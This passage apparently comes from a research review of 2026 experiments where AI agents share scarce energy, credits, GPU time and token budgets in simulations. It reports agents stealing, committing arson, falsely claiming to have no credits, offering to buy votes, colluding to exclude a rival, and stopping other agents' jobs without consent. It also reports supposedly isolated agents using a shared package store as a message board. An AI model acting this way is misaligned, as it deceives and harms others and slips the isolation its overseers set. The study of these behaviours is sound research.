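Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, studied a similar problem more systematically, with five small open models and 30 rounds per run. Agents use energy for every token they generate and earn it by answering exam questions. For example, generating 1,000 tokens uses about 30 units for a model of size 4 and about 45 for one of size 9, while answering an easy question earns 200. An agent that runs out of energy stops working until another agent donates some.

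When the instructions set the group's total energy as the goal, agents donated energy to revive others and sometimes ran out themselves. When the goal was their own energy, some made self-serving recommendations, but they rarely chose sabotage in a version that offered it. The thefts in snats's sessions may therefore depend on the model or the set-up, not only on the pressure to survive. Hansen and colleagues also ran a version without recommendations, and concluded that recommendations helped agents coordinate and choose more ambitious jobs.

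### Credits in simulated towns

The startup Emergence AI ran a much larger experiment in spring 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents decided where to go, whom to talk to and which of more than 120 tools to use.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days, the agents present their achievements and vote on who should receive more. They can also give credits to one another or steal them. As in snats's pool, the supply does not grow when agents use less.

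| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a blog post about the same experiment. They include punches and arson as well as thefts, so they are a poor measure of how agents shared credits. The paper gives a lower total of 237 crimes for the mixed town, only 24 of them thefts.

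Survival is also a poor measure of sharing. The GPT-5-mini agents all died within a week because they neglected the actions needed to survive, not because they fought over credits. The Gemini town had the most crime, yet all its agents survived.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Claude town was a largely stable democracy with "zero crime", though lying did not count as a crime. Akkil and colleagues compared agents' messages there with the record of credits and found 18 confirmed cases in which an agent asked for help by claiming to have no credits when it still had some.

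The Claude town had the highest count of false pleas, but this does not show that Claude agents lied most readily. A plea sent to five agents counted as five cases. The Grok town also lasted only about four days, so its four false pleas came to roughly one a day, about the same rate as in the Claude town.

The program that screened messages flagged no deception in the Claude town until the tenth day, so a week-long trial would have missed everything it found there. This is a good reason to run some simulations for longer than a few rounds.

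Agents also proposed many deals that were never completed. In the Grok town, they made about 25 offers to buy votes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals. One was an exchange of votes. In the other, an agent paid credits for support, but the recipient publicly rejected the arrangement and returned the credits.

Two thefts look more like punishment. In the mixed town, Flora, a Gemini agent, burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and burned the library twice. Kade, which had committed no crimes in the all-Claude town, then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. An agent that steals from an offender can punish it without reducing everyone else's supply, unlike a fisherman who responds to overfishing by catching more.

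The Claude agents made more use of formal rules. On the first day, they approved twelve measures, including a tax that took credits from inactive agents. Flora, which proposed the tax, had been assigned a role that included pushing for taxes and working towards an economy where "doing nothing is expensive". Every agent was also told that it could steal credits, but that this was illegal and risky.

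The roles and starting conditions were the same in every town, so they cannot explain why the towns ended so differently. The choice of model probably mattered, and Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes. However, their detailed figures come from one run per town, and they make no causal claims about the models. They also used cheaper models, which may behave differently from the best ones. Agents could talk in every town, so we cannot determine the effect of conversation by comparing the towns.

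### Computing queues and shared budgets

We found no published case of deployed agents negotiating over a computing queue, a request limit or a common budget. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest report, a brief account of an incident at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. The agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. The account does not establish whether the labels changed what any agent took.

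Agents can also share a real resource without negotiating. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents six days to train language models on a cluster of 64 graphics processors (GPUs). Each agent could use up to 16 at once, so four agents could fill the cluster. The agents worked in isolation, and a scheduler determined whose jobs ran.

The agents spent much of their time on queues, yet used only 6,905 of the roughly 9,200 GPU-hours the cluster could have supplied. An unused GPU-hour is lost, so holding back does not help a cluster recover as it helps a fishery. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a related kind of waste in a simulated service. When agents share computers, underuse is therefore a problem as well as overuse.

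Kumar and colleagues built a controlled test in which agents negotiate. Each agent has to reconstruct a program before a deadline, but all need the same machine to run code. Before each round of access, they state how long they want the machine and bid credits for a place in the queue. They can then message one another privately, and they vote on the order.

Kumar and colleagues examined more than 1,500 records from eight models. Some agents made lasting arrangements, such as taking turns, and gave up a better place to honour them. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Another kept its promise about how to vote but expected the combined votes to put it third anyway, so keeping a promise did not always mean giving something up.

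These arrangements appeared mainly in newer models and required agents to remember earlier tasks. In some, two agents excluded a rival with a similar claim by favouring each other. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent reasoned similarly about GPU time. It reasoned that eight cheap hours would remain and that it and one rival needed four each, so both could finish cheaply if a third agent got none. Agents that reach an agreement and keep it can therefore hurt someone outside it.

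When Kumar and colleagues counted negotiation time towards the agents' deadlines, agents sometimes saw it as a "negotiation tax" and avoided negotiating, so the researchers stopped the clock during negotiations in their main experiments. Agents whose deadlines keep running while they negotiate might talk less than these did.

### Talk and silence on a shared budget

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, also compared agents that could exchange messages with agents that could not. In one of their simulations, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent, and all the agents share one overnight token budget. The agents can start, stop and shrink jobs, including one another's. In one example, the researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

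The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result.

| Who manages the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Messages improved the result at least fourfold, a much clearer benefit than chat had for survival in GovSim. One likely reason is that each agent started out knowing only its own user's priorities, while GovSim's agents all start with the same information. Even with messages, separate agents did much worse than one agent in charge of everything.

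Inactivity and wasted tokens were bigger problems than greed. In larger groups, many agents never acted. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could exchange messages, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. Groups also wasted tokens on jobs they did not finish. Adding an agent to direct the others improved the results for both Claude models.

Some agents took tokens from others by stopping or shrinking the other agents' jobs without their agreement. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the agents were stopping less valuable work. Stopping or shrinking another agent's job could help the group while wronging that agent, as some broken promises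 did in Shi and colleagues' games.

Direct messages did not help in every setting. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents successfully rearranged 81 percent of urgent appointments without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them. The agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, so they had another way to pass on information.

In a third simulation, an agent could finalize a group's decision without having one person's request in view, a problem that GovSim's fixed rounds prevent. Agents acting for several people edited a shared food order or travel booking, and any of them could finalize it. One person had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request had usually been sent to the agent that finalized the order or booking, but that agent had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model. The group honoured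 the request in 56 to 68 percent of cases when that agent had it in view, compared with 19 to 36 percent when it did not.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these runs honoured the request, compared with 46 percent when the cases were rerun without the rule. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 percent. Agents that choose when to act can break an agreement because they have not yet read it, and a simple check can prevent some of these failures without any penalty.
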